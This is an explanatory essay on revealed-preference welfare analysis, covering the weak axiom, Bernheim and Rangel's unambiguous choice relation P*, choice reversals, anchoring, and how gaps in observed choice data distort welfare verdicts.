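# Revealed-preference welfare analysis with restricted choice data

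## What is revealed-preference welfare analysis, and what must be observed for it to work?

Revealed-preference welfare analysis is a way of judging whether a change leaves a person better or worse off by looking at what that person chooses, or would choose given the chance. Economists use it to evaluate policies. The theory dates to a 1938 paper by Paul Samuelson, who wanted an account of consumer behaviour that didn't rely on "utility", which nobody could observe. Samuelson was writing about what people buy. Inferring what is good for them from what they buy requires a further assumption, and much of the argument in this field is about that assumption, or about how many choices an analyst has to see before relying on it.

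The economist Douglas Bernheim gives the example of a policy that will result in a woman called Norma eating a salad instead of a sandwich. Whether she is better off sounds like a matter of opinion. The standard method replaces that question with a factual one, whether Norma would choose the salad over the sandwich.

Suppose an analyst sees a woman choose a salad at a lunch counter when a sandwich was also available. To draw a conclusion about her welfare, the analyst first infers from her choice that she prefers the salad, or at least doesn't prefer the sandwich. The analyst then infers from this preference that the salad is better for her.

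Both steps can fail. Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, list three assumptions of the standard approach: that the person correctly identifies the options, that the choices fit some ranking of them, and that this ranking matches the person's actual likes and dislikes. They imagine someone with a fault in his "operating system" who always picks whatever makes him least happy. His choices are consistent, so an observer could infer a complete ranking from them, but it would be the reverse of what he actually likes. More records of his choices would not expose the fault, because they only help the observer infer the ranking, not check whether it matches his likes and dislikes.

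### Menus and choice situations

A menu is the set of options a person can choose from on one occasion. Norma's is {salad, sandwich}. An ancillary condition is a feature of the occasion that may affect the choice but doesn't count as part of the menu, such as whether Norma orders at noon or the evening before, or which dish comes first on the board. A menu together with an ancillary condition is a choice situation, and a choice domain is the collection of choice situations under consideration. This framework comes from *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008).

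The analyst has to decide which details describe the option and which describe the occasion of choosing. If every detail went into the option, "salad ordered at noon" and "salad ordered the night before" would be different dishes. No two choices would ever conflict, but each option would appear in only one situation, so Norma's past choices would be no guide to any others. Bernheim and Rangel suggest imagining that somebody else makes the decision for her. If a planner must give a person either a red car or a green one, colour means the same thing whoever picks, so colour belongs to the car. "Chosen by Norma at noon" stops being true once the planner chooses, so the hour of choosing belongs to the occasion. Bernheim and Rangel would include hunger in the option by describing what the person eats in each state of hunger. They accept that other analysts may draw the line elsewhere.

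Counting the situations is also difficult. *Introductory Notes on Preference and Rational Choice* (Border, 2012) describes going to the same cafeteria on three days and having a burrito, then pasta, then sushi. These could be three choices from one menu or a single choice of a three-day plan. If a whole life is one very detailed plan, there is only ever one observation, and almost nothing follows from it. Border declines to debate the matter.

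### The weak axiom

One choice can't be inconsistent with anything. With two or more, the analyst can run a test, which economists call the weak axiom of revealed preference. If a person takes x from some menu that also contains y, then that person never takes y and turns down x when both are available. In symbols, let C(A) stand for the options the person is willing to take from menu A, allowing for ties. For any two menus A and B that both contain x and y:

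if x ∈ C(A) and y ∈ C(B), then x ∈ C(B).

Suppose Norma takes the salad from {salad, sandwich}, and soup is then added to the menu. She can take the salad again or switch to the soup without breaking the axiom. The soup wasn't on the first menu, so choosing it can't conflict with her earlier choice. But if she takes the sandwich and leaves the salad, she breaks the axiom, because she has now chosen each over the other when both were available. No ranking of the three dishes fits both choices, since the first requires the salad to rank above the sandwich and the second requires the sandwich to rank highest.

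A failure of this kind can mean either of two things, which Schenone (2023) separates with a pair of examples in *Disentangling Revealed Preference From Rationalization by a Preference*. In one, a shopper's choices between pairs of fruits rank apples first, bananas and kiwis equal second, and dates last. When offered all four at once, the shopper is willing to take apples or dates. The ranking is consistent, but it doesn't explain this choice because it puts dates last.

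In the other example, a traveller picks Amsterdam over Brussels, would take either of Brussels and Korea, and would take either of Amsterdam and Korea. From all three, the traveller would take Amsterdam or Korea. The pairwise comparisons explain every choice, since the traveller never chooses an option that loses to another on the menu. But they don't form a proper ranking, because if Korea ties with both cities, the cities should tie with each other, and the traveller prefers Amsterdam. An analyst who knows only that the weak axiom has failed can't tell which of the two problems is present. The difference matters for welfare because the shopper's pairwise choices do form a ranking, which the analyst can use if there is some reason to trust choices between two things over choices among four.

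### Pairs and triples

Samuelson stated the weak axiom for shoppers, whose menus consist of everything they can afford at given prices. In 1959 Kenneth Arrow made the theory much simpler by dropping budgets and assuming that the analyst knows what the person would choose from every finite menu. Provided the person always chooses something, the choices then satisfy the weak axiom if and only if there is a complete and transitive ranking of the options such that the person always takes whatever ranks highest on the menu. A complete ranking compares every two options. In a transitive ranking, if x is at least as good as y, and y at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z. Amartya Sen pointed out in 1971 that Arrow had assumed more than he needed, as recounted in *Consistent Rationalizability* (Bossert, Sprumont and Suzumura, 2002). It is enough for the menus with known choices to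 include every pair and every triple of options.

Border leaves it as an exercise to prove that the weak axiom implies the ranking, but the proof is short. It starts by calling x "revealed as good as" y if the person is willing to take x from some menu containing y.

Observing choices from every two-option menu makes the ranking complete, because the person chooses at least one option from each.

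If choices satisfy the weak axiom, observing them from every three-option menu ensures that the revealed preference relation is transitive. Suppose x is revealed as good as y, and y as good as z. From the menu {x, y, z}, the person must be willing to take at least one option. If she is willing to take z, the weak axiom requires that she also be willing to take y. If she is willing to take y, it requires that she also be willing to take x. So in every case she is willing to take x when z is available, which means x is revealed as good as z.

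Larger menus then look after themselves. Anything she takes is, by definition, revealed as good as everything else there. And anything that ranks at least as high as everything on the menu ranks at least as high as what she took, so by the weak axiom she is willing to take it as well. (Strictly, the proof also needs one-option menus, or a convention that every option is as good as itself.)

The proof shows why the domain condition is needed. Its middle step requires the triples. Without them, a person could choose x over y, y over z, and z over x from three pairs without violating the weak axiom. Without some of the pairs, two options may never appear together on a menu from which she chooses either. Two choices can violate the axiom only if their menus share at least two options. When few menus are observed, few overlap this much, so a person can pass the test because she had too few opportunities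 to fail it.

For ten options, a complete data set covers 1,013 choice problems, according to de Clippel and Rozen. Observing only Sen's pairs and triples reduces that to 165, which a patient experimenter might manage, but with a hundred options there are more than 166,000 pairs and triples. Junnan He, in *A Generalization of Sen's Unification Theorem*, objects that choices from menus of two or three do not occur in real life, and Border says that social scientists never have data as rich as Arrow's domain.

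Sen replied that even the traditional theory assumes consistency far beyond its data, since analysts observe only a few of the infinitely many budgets a shopper might face. If that assumption is reasonable for unobserved budgets, he saw no reason to reject it for pairs and triples. This is a fair defence of the theory, but it concedes that the ranking rests partly on choices nobody has observed. Border thinks the verdict depends on what the theory is for. A theorem that assumes choices from every pair and triple is no use to someone testing whether real purchases fit a ranking. But Arrow and Sen also had group decisions in mind, and a committee can ask whether a voting procedure would behave consistently on menus it will never face.

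Another option is to strengthen the axiom and drop the condition on the domain. Marcel Richter did this in 1966 with a rule that applies to chains of revealed preference. For example, if x is revealed as good as u, u as good as v, and v as good as y, then the person may not take y and refuse x. This rule guarantees that some complete ranking fits the record, however patchy the record is. Bossert, Sprumont and Suzumura (2001), in *Rationalizability of Choice Functions on General Domains Without Full Transitivity*, remark that some may think Arrow's simplification requires far too much. Richter's approach has a drawback for welfare analysis, because a patchy record may fit several rankings, and a given change may be an improvement under one but not another.

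### Evidence of welfare, or its definition

Even a perfect record leaves the second step, from preference to welfare, and economists understand that step in two ways.

On one reading, people have objectives, their welfare consists in meeting those objectives, and their choices are evidence of what the objectives are. Kőszegi and Rabin hold this view in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* but acknowledge its limits. Their main point is that well-being may depend on the menu as well as on what the person chooses from it, and choices within a menu can't show whether it does. For example, someone who always shares with others when she can may do so because giving makes her happy, or only to avoid guilt, in which case she would be happier if the chance had never come up. Her behaviour is the same in both cases. Offering her a way to avoid the situation may not reveal which is true, since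 she may feel just as guilty about taking it.

Any welfare conclusion needs some assumption that choices alone can't confirm. Kőszegi and Rabin argue that, with a sensible assumption, choices can even show that a person is making a mistake. Their example is a gambler choosing between two bets on a coin. One pays $120 on heads and $90 on tails, and the other pays $85 on heads and $120 on tails. Before seeing any flips, the gambler prefers the first bet, which is worth more on a fair coin. After three heads in a row, the gambler takes the second. If how much the gambler values money doesn't depend on the coin, the natural explanation is a belief that tails is "due".

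The other reading defines welfare by choice, without appeal to hidden objectives. Calling x better than y for Norma just means that she chooses x, and not y, from {x, y}. Bernheim and Rangel adopt this reading, partly because it spares them from guessing at the psychology behind odd behaviour. Where choices conflict, they replace the usual ranking with an "unambiguous choice relation", written P*, which ranks x above y if the person never chooses y when x is available.

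Bernheim (2008), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, offers several possible reasons to defer to people's choices: choices may be good proxies for well-being, a general policy of deference may make for better government, or choice may deserve respect in itself. The proxy argument returns to the first reading, in which choices matter because they reflect something else. The other two don't, but they have difficulty with Rubinstein and Salant's example of a man who reliably picks what makes him miserable, since he would count as well off if choice defined welfare.

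Bernheim changed his position in a later article. He rejects the idea that people have "true preferences" already in their heads, and suggests that they weigh the different aspects of their experience only when they have to choose or answer a question. He still defers to choices, but only those based on a correct understanding of what the options lead to.

If choices are evidence of welfare, other evidence, such as a survey of how people feel, can help the analyst assess welfare when a choice is not observed. If choices define welfare, the analyst needs to know what the person would have chosen, and other evidence is useful only for predicting that.

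### Unseen, discarded and misread choices

An analyst's usable choice data can fall short of Arrow's domain in several ways, so it helps to distinguish two sets of choice situations. The observed domain contains those for which the analyst has data. The welfare-relevant domain contains those in which the analyst accepts choices as guidance about welfare.

Some situations are outside the observed domain. The lunch counter has never served soup and salad on the same day, so nobody has seen Norma choose between them.

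The analyst observes other situations but leaves them out of the welfare-relevant domain, which is called pruning. For example, Norma once ordered the sandwich when she was drunk, and the analyst excludes that order. Pruning requires a judgement about which choices to trust, whereas a gap in the data may exist only because of what the counter happened to serve. Both pruning and gaps can leave the analyst without a pair or triple that the classical result needs. Bernheim and Rangel's more permissive framework does not remove this problem. They drop the weak axiom but still assume that every finite menu appears in the welfare-relevant domain under at least one ancillary condition.

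The remaining problem is choice set misspecification, in which the analyst observes and keeps the choice but is wrong about which options were available. For example, if the salad sold out before Norma reached the counter, an analyst working from the printed menu would record that she turned it down. This does more damage than a missing observation because it adds a false comparison to the data.

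An analyst can infer the wrong preference even after correctly listing every available option. In another of Bernheim's examples, Norma picks a yellow box of pears over a red box of apples, misremembering the yellow box as holding bananas. An analyst who has looked inside both boxes will conclude that she prefers pears to apples, when she actually prefers apples. Rubinstein and Salant describe a person who receives the files of two candidates, A and B, in alphabetical order and takes A without reading either file, because the person likes to take whatever is on top of the pile. An observer wrongly concludes that this person prefers candidate A.

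## How can welfare be judged when a person's choices conflict?

Norma chooses a salad over a sandwich when she orders lunch the evening before, but chooses the sandwich when she orders at noon. The analyst has seen both choices and knows the menu, but still can't say which lunch is better for her. Choosing differently from the same menu under different ancillary conditions is called a choice reversal.

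An analyst might trust the evening order more because Norma places it away from temptation. But people may appreciate food properly only when they are about to eat it, which would make the noon order the better guide. Bernheim and Rangel argue that choices alone can't settle which order to trust. They keep both orders and draw conclusions only where her choices agree.

### What counts as the same choice

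Someone could deny that Norma's choices conflict by describing the options as "salad chosen by Norma the evening before" and "sandwich chosen by Norma at noon". Bernheim and Rangel's test of handing the decision to somebody else shows why such descriptions don't help. If the canteen manager has to pick Norma's lunch, the manager can only provide "salad chosen by the manager" or "sandwich chosen by the manager". Norma has never chosen between those and never could, so her past choices can't guide the manager.

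A compromise would be to describe each option by when it is chosen but not by who chooses it, as in "salad chosen at noon." The manager could then copy Norma's choices, but would have to serve her the sandwich if the order was placed at noon and the salad if it was placed the evening before. As Bernheim and Rangel point out, no existing work on such reversals adopts this standard. Noon matters because of how it affects Norma when she chooses, so it no longer matters when the manager chooses for her.

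Bernheim explains that, by the same test, Norma's hunger when she orders is an ancillary condition, but her hunger when she eats is part of the option.

The test is less convincing if the act of choosing affects well-being. For someone who shares only to avoid guilt, for example, delegating the decision also changes the experience. But the calculations that follow work whichever choices an analyst counts as evidence of welfare, and if two analysts reach different conclusions because they counted different choices, readers can see this from the framework.

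### Two relations, worked out for one set of choices

Write C(X, d) for the options a person is willing to take from menu X under ancillary condition d. Alongside P*, Bernheim and Rangel define a weaker relation, R′. Over the situations in the welfare-relevant domain, the two are:

- x P* y if, in every situation (X, d) where x and y are both on the menu, y ∉ C(X, d). The person never takes y when x is available.
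- x R′ y if, in every such situation, y ∈ C(X, d) implies x ∈ C(X, d). The person is never willing to take y unless she is also willing to take x.

Suppose soup joins the menu and Norma chooses as follows.

| Menu | Ordering the evening before | Ordering at noon |
|---|---|---|
| salad, sandwich | salad | sandwich |
| salad, soup | salad | salad |
| sandwich, soup | either | sandwich |
| salad, sandwich, soup | salad | sandwich |

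She never takes the soup when salad is available, so salad P* soup. Sandwich P* soup does not hold, because the evening before she would accept either. But whenever she would accept the soup with the sandwich available, she would also accept the sandwich, so sandwich R′ soup. Soup R′ sandwich does not hold, because at noon she accepts only the sandwich. Neither relation holds in either direction between the salad and the sandwich.

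A manager who replaces Norma's soup with a salad therefore makes her better off. Replacing her sandwich with a salad has an ambiguous effect, and Bernheim and Rangel would not try to resolve the ambiguity.

If a person always chooses exactly one option, P* and R′ coincide for any two different options. If her choices also satisfy the weak axiom and don't depend on ancillary conditions, both relations reduce to the ordinary ranking.

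### Why P* has no cycles

P* never ranks options in a cycle, however erratic the person's choices are, provided that every finite menu appears in the welfare-relevant domain under some ancillary condition and the person always chooses something from the menu. A criterion that ranked salad above sandwich, sandwich above soup and soup above salad would be useless for choosing among the three.

To see why, suppose there were a cycle x₁ P* x₂, x₂ P* x₃, and so on up to xₙ P* x₁. The menu containing all n options is finite, so it is in the domain, and the person takes something from it. But by the definition of P*, she never takes an option when the one just before it in the cycle is available. Every option in the cycle is on this menu, so she can't take any of them, which contradicts the assumption that she takes something.

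The argument still works if only one link in the cycle is P* and the rest are R′. If x₁ P* x₂, she won't take x₂ from the big menu. Since x₂ R′ x₃, she would take x₃ only if she would also take x₂, so she won't take x₃ either. Continuing round the cycle eliminates every option, including x₁. A planner can therefore make a series of swaps, each no worse by R′ and at least one better by P*, and the starting point will never turn out to be as good as the end.

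Counting x as better than y whenever x R′ y holds and y R′ x doesn't can produce cycles. Suppose Norma chooses salad over sandwich, sandwich over soup and soup over salad when offered two dishes, but would accept any of the three when offered all of them. This looser standard then ranks the dishes in a cycle, while P* ranks none of them, because she is willing to take every dish from the full menu.

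If her choices are the same except that she takes only the salad from the full menu, then salad P* sandwich and sandwich P* soup both hold, but salad P* soup doesn't, because she takes soup when only soup and salad are on offer. P* is therefore not transitive, but it has no cycles, which is enough to guarantee that every finite menu contains at least one option that no other option ranks above under P*. Bernheim and Rangel call such an option a weak welfare optimum. The salad is the only one on the full menu.

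### The most discerning criterion that never overrules a choice

Analysts could build other criteria from the same choices, but Bernheim and Rangel prefer P* because it never overrules a choice. A criterion overrules a choice if the person is willing to take y from a menu, in a situation the analyst accepts as welfare-relevant, and the criterion ranks another option on that menu above y. P* ranks x above y only if she never takes y in such situations when x is available. A criterion that ranked more pairs than P* would have to overrule some of her choices.

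A criterion that ranked nothing would also never overrule a choice, but P* makes the most comparisons of any criterion with this property. To see why, let Q be any criterion that never overrules a choice, and suppose it ranks x above y. If the person had ever chosen y when x was available, Q would overrule that choice. So she never has, which means x P* y. P* therefore makes every comparison that Q makes.

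Anyone who claims that the salad is better for Norma than the sandwich must therefore overrule her noon order or give a reason to exclude it from the domain of choices used to judge her welfare.

The "never overrules" guarantee covers only choices inside the welfare-relevant domain. An option can also be optimal in a menu without being chosen from it. Bernheim and Rangel imagine a shopper who takes strawberry jam whenever there is one other flavour, but takes nothing when there are thirty. Taking nothing may be best for this shopper when there are thirty flavours, or strawberry may be, since the shopper picks it in every simple comparison and the long shelf is overwhelming. Both options are optimal under P*.

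In his later article, Bernheim derives P* from three requirements. The criterion must have no cycles, it must rank x above y whenever the person never chooses y with x available, and it must not overrule choices. Only P* satisfies all three. The second requirement makes the criterion rank every pair that P* ranks, and the third stops it from ranking any others, so the first follows from the other two.

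The case for P* then depends mostly on whether the ban is reasonable. Bernheim and Rangel (2007), in *Toward Choice-Theoretic Foundations for Behavioral Welfare Economics*, base it on the libertarian principle that it is better to give people what they would choose for themselves than what someone else would choose for them. Bernheim's later defence is more procedural. Analysts should remove every choice they can show to be mistaken before constructing the ranking. If they have done that, they have no grounds for calling any of the remaining choices a mistake.

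### Unanimity among selves

Economists often describe a person with conflicting choices as a group of "selves", and count a change as an improvement if every self prefers it. Bernheim and Rangel show that this gives the same answer as P*, provided that every menu occurs under every ancillary condition and that, under each condition, the person chooses as if maximising some utility function. P* then ranks x above y exactly when every self strictly prefers x to y.

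If every self strictly prefers x to y, no self ever takes y when x is available, so x P* y. Conversely, suppose x P* y. Then under each condition the person doesn't take y from the menu {x, y}, so the self for that condition must prefer x. This step requires every menu to occur under every condition.

Norma's table meets both requirements. Her evening self ranks salad first and ties sandwich and soup, while her noon self ranks sandwich first, then salad, then soup. The only strict preference they share is for salad over soup, which is also the only comparison in P*.

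The selves are a calculating device. Bernheim stresses that his framework starts from choices, so it doesn't combine conflicting preferences. If two psychological theories predict the same choices, P* is the same under both, but a method that combined preferences might produce different welfare judgments.

### A number that changes what people will pay

In 2003 Dan Ariely and colleagues described what they called "coherent arbitrariness". Drawing attention to a number shifts people's choices, but for any given number those choices are consistent with one another, as standard theory requires. Ariely and colleagues considered this damaging to revealed preference. Bernheim and Rangel treat the number, or anchor, as an ancillary condition and find that a good deal of welfare analysis remains possible.

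Suppose a woman values y dollars and z bottles of wine at

y + d·v(z),

where v(z) is her valuation under a neutral anchor and d depends on the number she has just seen. Let d range from 0.8 to 1.2. If a case of wine is worth $100 to her when d = 1, she will pay between $80 and $120 for it, depending on the anchor. Buying it for less than $80 unambiguously makes her better off, buying it for more than $120 unambiguously makes her worse off, and prices in between give no clear verdict.

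The same method gives a range for the compensation she needs when prices rise. Say wine goes from $4 to $6 a bottle, and under a neutral anchor she cuts her purchases from six bottles to four. The four she still buys cost her $8 more. The two she gives up were worth $10 to her and used to cost $8, so losing them costs her another $2. Standard theory puts the compensation at $10. With the anchor in play, those two bottles are worth anything from $8 to $12, so the total runs from $8 to $12. In general, if the price goes from p₀ to p₁ and purchases fall from z₀ to z₁, the compensation under anchor d is

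m(d) = (p₁ − p₀)z₁ + d[v(z₀) − v(z₁)] − p₀(z₀ − z₁),

and the highest and lowest values of d give the two ends of the range. Above the range she is unambiguously better off than before the price rise, and below it she is unambiguously worse off.

If the government changes only the anchor, leaving prices and options alone, the range always includes zero. The same is true of any other ancillary condition, such as a default or the order of a list. Without pruning, this framework can therefore never count a change in presentation alone as an improvement.

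### How much does P* leave unranked?

Critics usually object that P* ranks too few pairs of options. Rubinstein and Salant (2012), in *Eliciting Welfare Preferences from Behavioural Data Sets*, add that it ranks fewer as the data grow, because a new ancillary condition can introduce conflicting choices but can't remove existing conflicts. They prefer to assume that people have an underlying ranking and propose a theory of how circumstances distort it.

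They show what such a theory can add with the example of a man who chooses among a, b and c, always presented in alphabetical order. On Mondays he takes c if he can and otherwise a. On Fridays he takes a if he can and otherwise c. P* doesn't rank a against c. But suppose he takes the first option that seems good enough, or the best one if none does. On Mondays he passes over a to reach c, so a wasn't good enough and c must be better. His Friday choice doesn't contradict this, since on a day when he is less demanding he would stop at a without considering c.

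A theory of mistakes can even reverse a ranking given by P*. Suppose someone ranks four options c, b, a, d on one occasion and d, b, a, c on another. P* ranks b above a because b is above a both times. Suppose also that whenever this person mistakenly reverses two options, she also reverses the order of everything between them. Her true ranking could then be c, a, b, d. She would have swapped the middle pair on the first occasion and reversed the whole list on the second. Rubinstein and Salant show that every true ranking compatible with this theory puts a above b.

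Bernheim replies to objections of this kind that evidence good enough to establish such a theory would also justify restricting the domain or reinterpreting the choices. Restricting the domain wouldn't help here, because b is above a in both reports, so discarding either one leaves the verdict unchanged. The analyst would have to reinterpret the reports, which requires the theory of mistakes that Bernheim hoped to avoid. Still, the example assumes that there is a true ranking to recover. Robert Sugden has criticised behavioural welfare economics for relying on "latent" preferences of this sort, a critique that Thoma (2021) calls powerful.

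Bernheim and Rangel themselves answer the complaint with a set of convergence theorems. The theorems consider a series of people whose choices converge to those of a standard consumer with a continuous utility function, on every menu and under every condition. Under mild technical assumptions, the set of options that P* ranks above any given option approaches the set with higher utility, the two ends of the compensation range approach the standard figure, and the welfare optima approach the options with the highest utility. In the wine example, an anchor that moves valuations by 1 per cent instead of 20 gives a range of $9.90 to $10.10.

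These theorems justify the common practice of ignoring small anomalies in people's choices. Economists previously had no proof that this was safe, because they had no welfare criterion that covered inconsistent choices and could be compared with the standard one. But the theorems don't help when conflicts are large, and a conflict that looks small can grow.

A widely used model of impatience shows how. On any given day, a person values a plan c = (c₁, c₂, …) at

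U(c) = u(c₁) + β[δu(c₂) + δ²u(c₃) + …],

where u is never negative, δ is an ordinary daily discount factor, and β, also below one, marks down everything that isn't today. The equivalence with unanimous selves fails here, since nobody can choose on Friday what to eat the previous Monday. Bernheim and Rangel work out P* directly and find that c′ P* c″ holds only if W(c′) > U(c″), where

W(c) = u(c₁) + βδu(c₂) + (βδ)²u(c₃) + …

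W applies β again for each further day of delay, because a person who decides in stages can be impatient at every stage.

As a result, a plan that gives her more every day may still not rank higher. She might refuse it today because she foresees that, if she accepts, she will swap it tomorrow for something that will tempt her then but looks terrible now. With β = 0.95 and δ close to one, a year-long plan would need to provide about 17 times as much utility every day to rank above another with constant daily utility. Even with β = 0.999, it would need to provide about a fifth more. Bernheim and Rangel accept that in such cases the criterion may be useful only over short horizons, for brief procrastination but not for retirement saving, unless the analyst prunes the domain.

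The gaps also matter when a policy affects many people. Bernheim and Rangel call an outcome efficient if P* ranks no alternative higher for everyone. They prove that competitive markets with profit-maximising firms produce efficient outcomes in this sense, with almost no restrictions on how consumers choose, provided that every choice is welfare-relevant. But the fewer comparisons P* makes, the more easily an outcome qualifies as efficient, which weakens the result. *Distributive Justice for Behavioural Welfare Economics* warns that incomplete rankings can make many or even all allocations efficient. It proposes utilitarian methods, which add up benefits across people and can sometimes identify a single best allocation even when individual rankings are incomplete.

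Bouacida and Martin (2020), in *Predictive Power in Behavioral Welfare Economics*, measured how much P* leaves unranked in practice, using data from an experiment in which 102 students chose between ways of receiving €48 in instalments. Just over half made choices that no ranking could explain. Even for them, P* included 80 per cent of the comparisons in a complete ranking, and left an average of 1.32 optimal options on menus of two to four. This is encouraging, but it doesn't fully answer Rubinstein and Salant's concern about people choosing under many different conditions. Each student saw each menu only once, so the experiment couldn't detect anyone choosing differently from the same menu.

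Bouacida and Martin also studied ten years of grocery purchases by 1,193 people living alone. Every shopper made some inconsistent choices, yet P* compared 99.2 per cent of the possible pairs of baskets each had bought. For 19 per cent of the shoppers, however, P* contained cycles, because their purchases covered only some of the menus that the no-cycle proof requires.

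## What happens to the welfare verdict when some choice situations are never observed?

Gaps in the record let P* cycle for some of the grocery shoppers in Bouacida and Martin's data. Less visibly, gaps can also make P* rank more pairs than it would with a full record, since P* ranks fewer pairs as the data grow, as Rubinstein and Salant complain.

### Gaps add comparisons

Suppose x P* y holds, and the analyst then loses some of the situations that offer both options. The person never chooses y in those that remain, so x P* y still holds. The same argument works for R′, which also sets a condition on every situation that offers both options. As Bernheim and Rangel note, both relations can therefore only gain comparisons as the domain shrinks.

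When all eight of Norma's orders are observed, for example, P* ranks only salad above soup. If only the four evening orders are observed, P* also ranks salad above the sandwich. If only the four noon orders are observed, P* ranks all three dishes, with the sandwich first, salad second and soup last.

The rule doesn't cover the looser standard from the previous section, which counts x as better than y when x R′ y holds and y R′ x doesn't. In the evening Norma would accept either the sandwich or the soup, so an analyst with only the evening orders sees a tie. At noon she insists on the sandwich, so adding the noon orders makes the sandwich better by this standard.

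Unobserved choice situations distort the welfare verdict most when they hide a reversal. For example, a person might choose x from the menu {x, y} under one ancillary condition and y from the same menu under another.

| Choices on record | Verdict of P* |
|---|---|
| Both conditions | Neither option ranks above the other |
| Condition 1 only | x is better |
| Condition 2 only | y is better |

Each half of the record gives a firm verdict, and the two verdicts are opposite. An analyst who has only one half cannot detect the conflict, because P* is the same whether the person would choose x under every condition or the analyst has never seen condition 2.

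Collecting more data from the same situations doesn't solve the problem. If the canteen takes orders only at noon, when Norma always chooses the sandwich over the salad, even a thousand orders will leave the sandwich ranked above the salad. A single evening order for the salad would remove that comparison. Analysts who deliberately discard situations add comparisons to P* in the same way, but they can at least be asked for their reasons.

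If the analyst has seen the person take y with x available, in a situation that counts for welfare, then x P* y fails, and no further observation can restore it. Any comparison that P* does make on an incomplete record is provisional. In the grocery data, P* compared almost every pair of baskets, but some of those comparisons may hold only because the shopper never faced a situation that would have overturned them.

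### Options that never meet

Suppose the lunch counter never serves salad and soup on the same day. Norma has then never taken the soup when salad was available, because there was no such occasion, so salad P* soup. For the same reason, soup P* salad. Both statements are vacuously true, and together they rank each dish above the other. R′ also holds in both directions, which would normally indicate a tie, but there is no evidence of one.

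P* can rank two options above each other even when both appear on an observed menu. If the only recorded choice is z from {x, y, z}, the person has never chosen x when y was available, or y when x was available, so P* ranks x above y and y above x. Bernheim and Rangel's assumptions exclude this case, as well as the case where x and y never appear together. They require {x, y} to be in the domain and the person to choose something from it, and that choice rules out at least one of the two rankings.

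An analyst who lacks that menu could tighten the definition by counting x as better than y only if the person has chosen x at least once with y available and has never chosen y with x available. Then no two options can each rank above the other. But a new observation can create a comparison as well as destroy one, and a pair may be unranked because the choices conflict or because data are missing. Reporting these two cases separately would be sensible, since more data might resolve the second but can't remove a conflict.

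### A cycle made of pairs

Even the tighter definition allows longer cycles. In an example from Bernheim and Rangel, a person chooses a from {a, b}, b from {b, c} and c from {a, c}. If these are the only menus observed, then a P* b, b P* c and c P* a, with each comparison based on a choice the person made. A planner who followed P* could move her from a to c, from c to b and from b back to a, and would have to count every step as an improvement. No option on the menu {a, b, c} is optimal, because P* ranks another option above each one.

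Her choice from {a, b, c} would break the cycle, just as Norma's choice from the full menu kept P* free of cycles when her pairwise choices formed one. Bernheim and Rangel suppose that this person chooses a, but b and c are just as possible.

| Taken from {a, b, c} | Comparison lost | Comparisons left | Optimum on {a, b, c} |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | c P* a | a P* b, b P* c | a |
| b | a P* b | b P* c, c P* a | b |
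| c | b P* c | c P* a, a P* b | c |

The analyst therefore can't tell from the three pairs which option is best on the full menu, because that depends entirely on the one choice the analyst hasn't seen. Some records contain only choices between two options, including much of the data used to train AI systems.

### Checking for longer loops

The weak axiom can't detect a circle of pairs, but Richter's rule about chains of choices, known as congruence, can.

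Wakker (1989), in *A Graph-Theoretic Approach to Revealed Preference*, gives a way to draw the difference. For each observed menu, draw an arrow from every option the person would take to every other option on the menu. An arrow from x to y is reversible if she would also take y from that same menu. The weak axiom requires every loop of two arrows to consist of reversible ones. Congruence requires the same of every loop, however long. Put formally, take a chain

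x = x₀, x₁, x₂, …, xₙ = y,

in which she was willing to take each option from some menu that also contained the next. Congruence then forbids her to take y and refuse x from any menu that contains both.

In the example, the arrows run from a to b, b to c, and c back to a. None is reversible, so her choices fail.

Richter (1966), in *Revealed Preference Theory*, proved not only that congruence guarantees a ranking that fits the record, but also that any record with such a ranking satisfies congruence. Wakker's proof of the guarantee builds the ranking out of the arrows. Wherever no path connects two options in either direction, add an arrow between them, pointing either way. The new arrow can't complete a loop, since there was no path back. Once every two options are connected, the arrows give the ranking. (With infinitely many options, this last step needs a standard result of set theory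 called Zorn's lemma.)

When the data include choices from every pair and triple, any forbidden loop also implies a violation of the weak axiom. In the example, any choice from {a, b, c} would violate the axiom when combined with her choice from one of the pairs.

The difficulty for welfare analysis comes from the comparisons the analyst had to add to the observed choices. Suppose we observe only that a person chooses a from {a, b} and c from {c, d}. These choices satisfy congruence, and six rankings without ties fit them. All six place a above b and c above d, but they agree on no other pair. Moving the person from b to c is an improvement under five of the rankings and a loss under the sixth. That doesn't make an improvement five times as likely as a loss, because the observed choices don't show that the six rankings are equally probable.

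A cautious analyst could keep only the comparisons on which all the fitting rankings agree. These place x above y when a path of arrows leads from x to y and at least one arrow on it is irreversible. New choices add arrows, so this method gains comparisons as the record grows, until a choice violates congruence and no ranking fits. P* instead loses comparisons as the record grows. It doesn't assume that a person has one stable ranking, which each choice would reveal more of, so a new situation can only add conflicts between her choices.

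Real purchase records also omit some of what congruence requires, because they list only what a person took from a menu and not everything she would have accepted. If ties can stay hidden, any record could have come from someone who is indifferent between all options. As Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) explain in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, economists who study shopping avoid this problem by assuming that shoppers always prefer more goods to fewer. If a shopper passes up a basket that costs less than the one she buys, the cheaper basket must be strictly worse for her, since she could have had it with something extra. The generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, forbids loops of revealed preference that contain such a strict preference. Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite record of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if the shopper could have been maximizing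 a continuous utility function that increases with the amounts consumed.

### Theories that fit until the next menu

Bernheim and Rangel would accept a prediction of the choice from {a, b, c} in place of an observation, if it came from a reliable model of the person's behaviour. The standard model can't explain someone whose pairwise choices form a cycle, but economists have proposed many theories of less orderly choice. An analyst might look for one that explains the observed choices and use it to predict the rest.

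de Clippel and Rozen (2021), in *Bounded rationality and limited data sets*, found a trap in this procedure. A theory can fit every observed menu even though no choice from some unobserved menu would be compatible with it. They therefore propose a stricter test, under which observed choices are consistent with a theory only if the analyst can extend them to a full set of choices, one from every possible menu, that the theory allows.

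This problem doesn't arise in the standard theory, because a ranking that explains the observed menus also has a top option on every other menu. Suppose instead that people choose an option that nothing else on the menu "beats", where beating can be any one-way relation. This theory fits the three circular pairs if a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. But then every option on {a, b, c} is beaten, so under this theory the person can't choose anything from that menu.

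The independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) can mislead in the same way. One version requires a person who takes x from a menu to take x from any smaller menu that contains it. Her choices from the three pairs satisfy this trivially, because no pair contains another. But any choice from {a, b, c} would violate it. If she took a, for example, IIA would require her to take a from {a, c}, where she took c.

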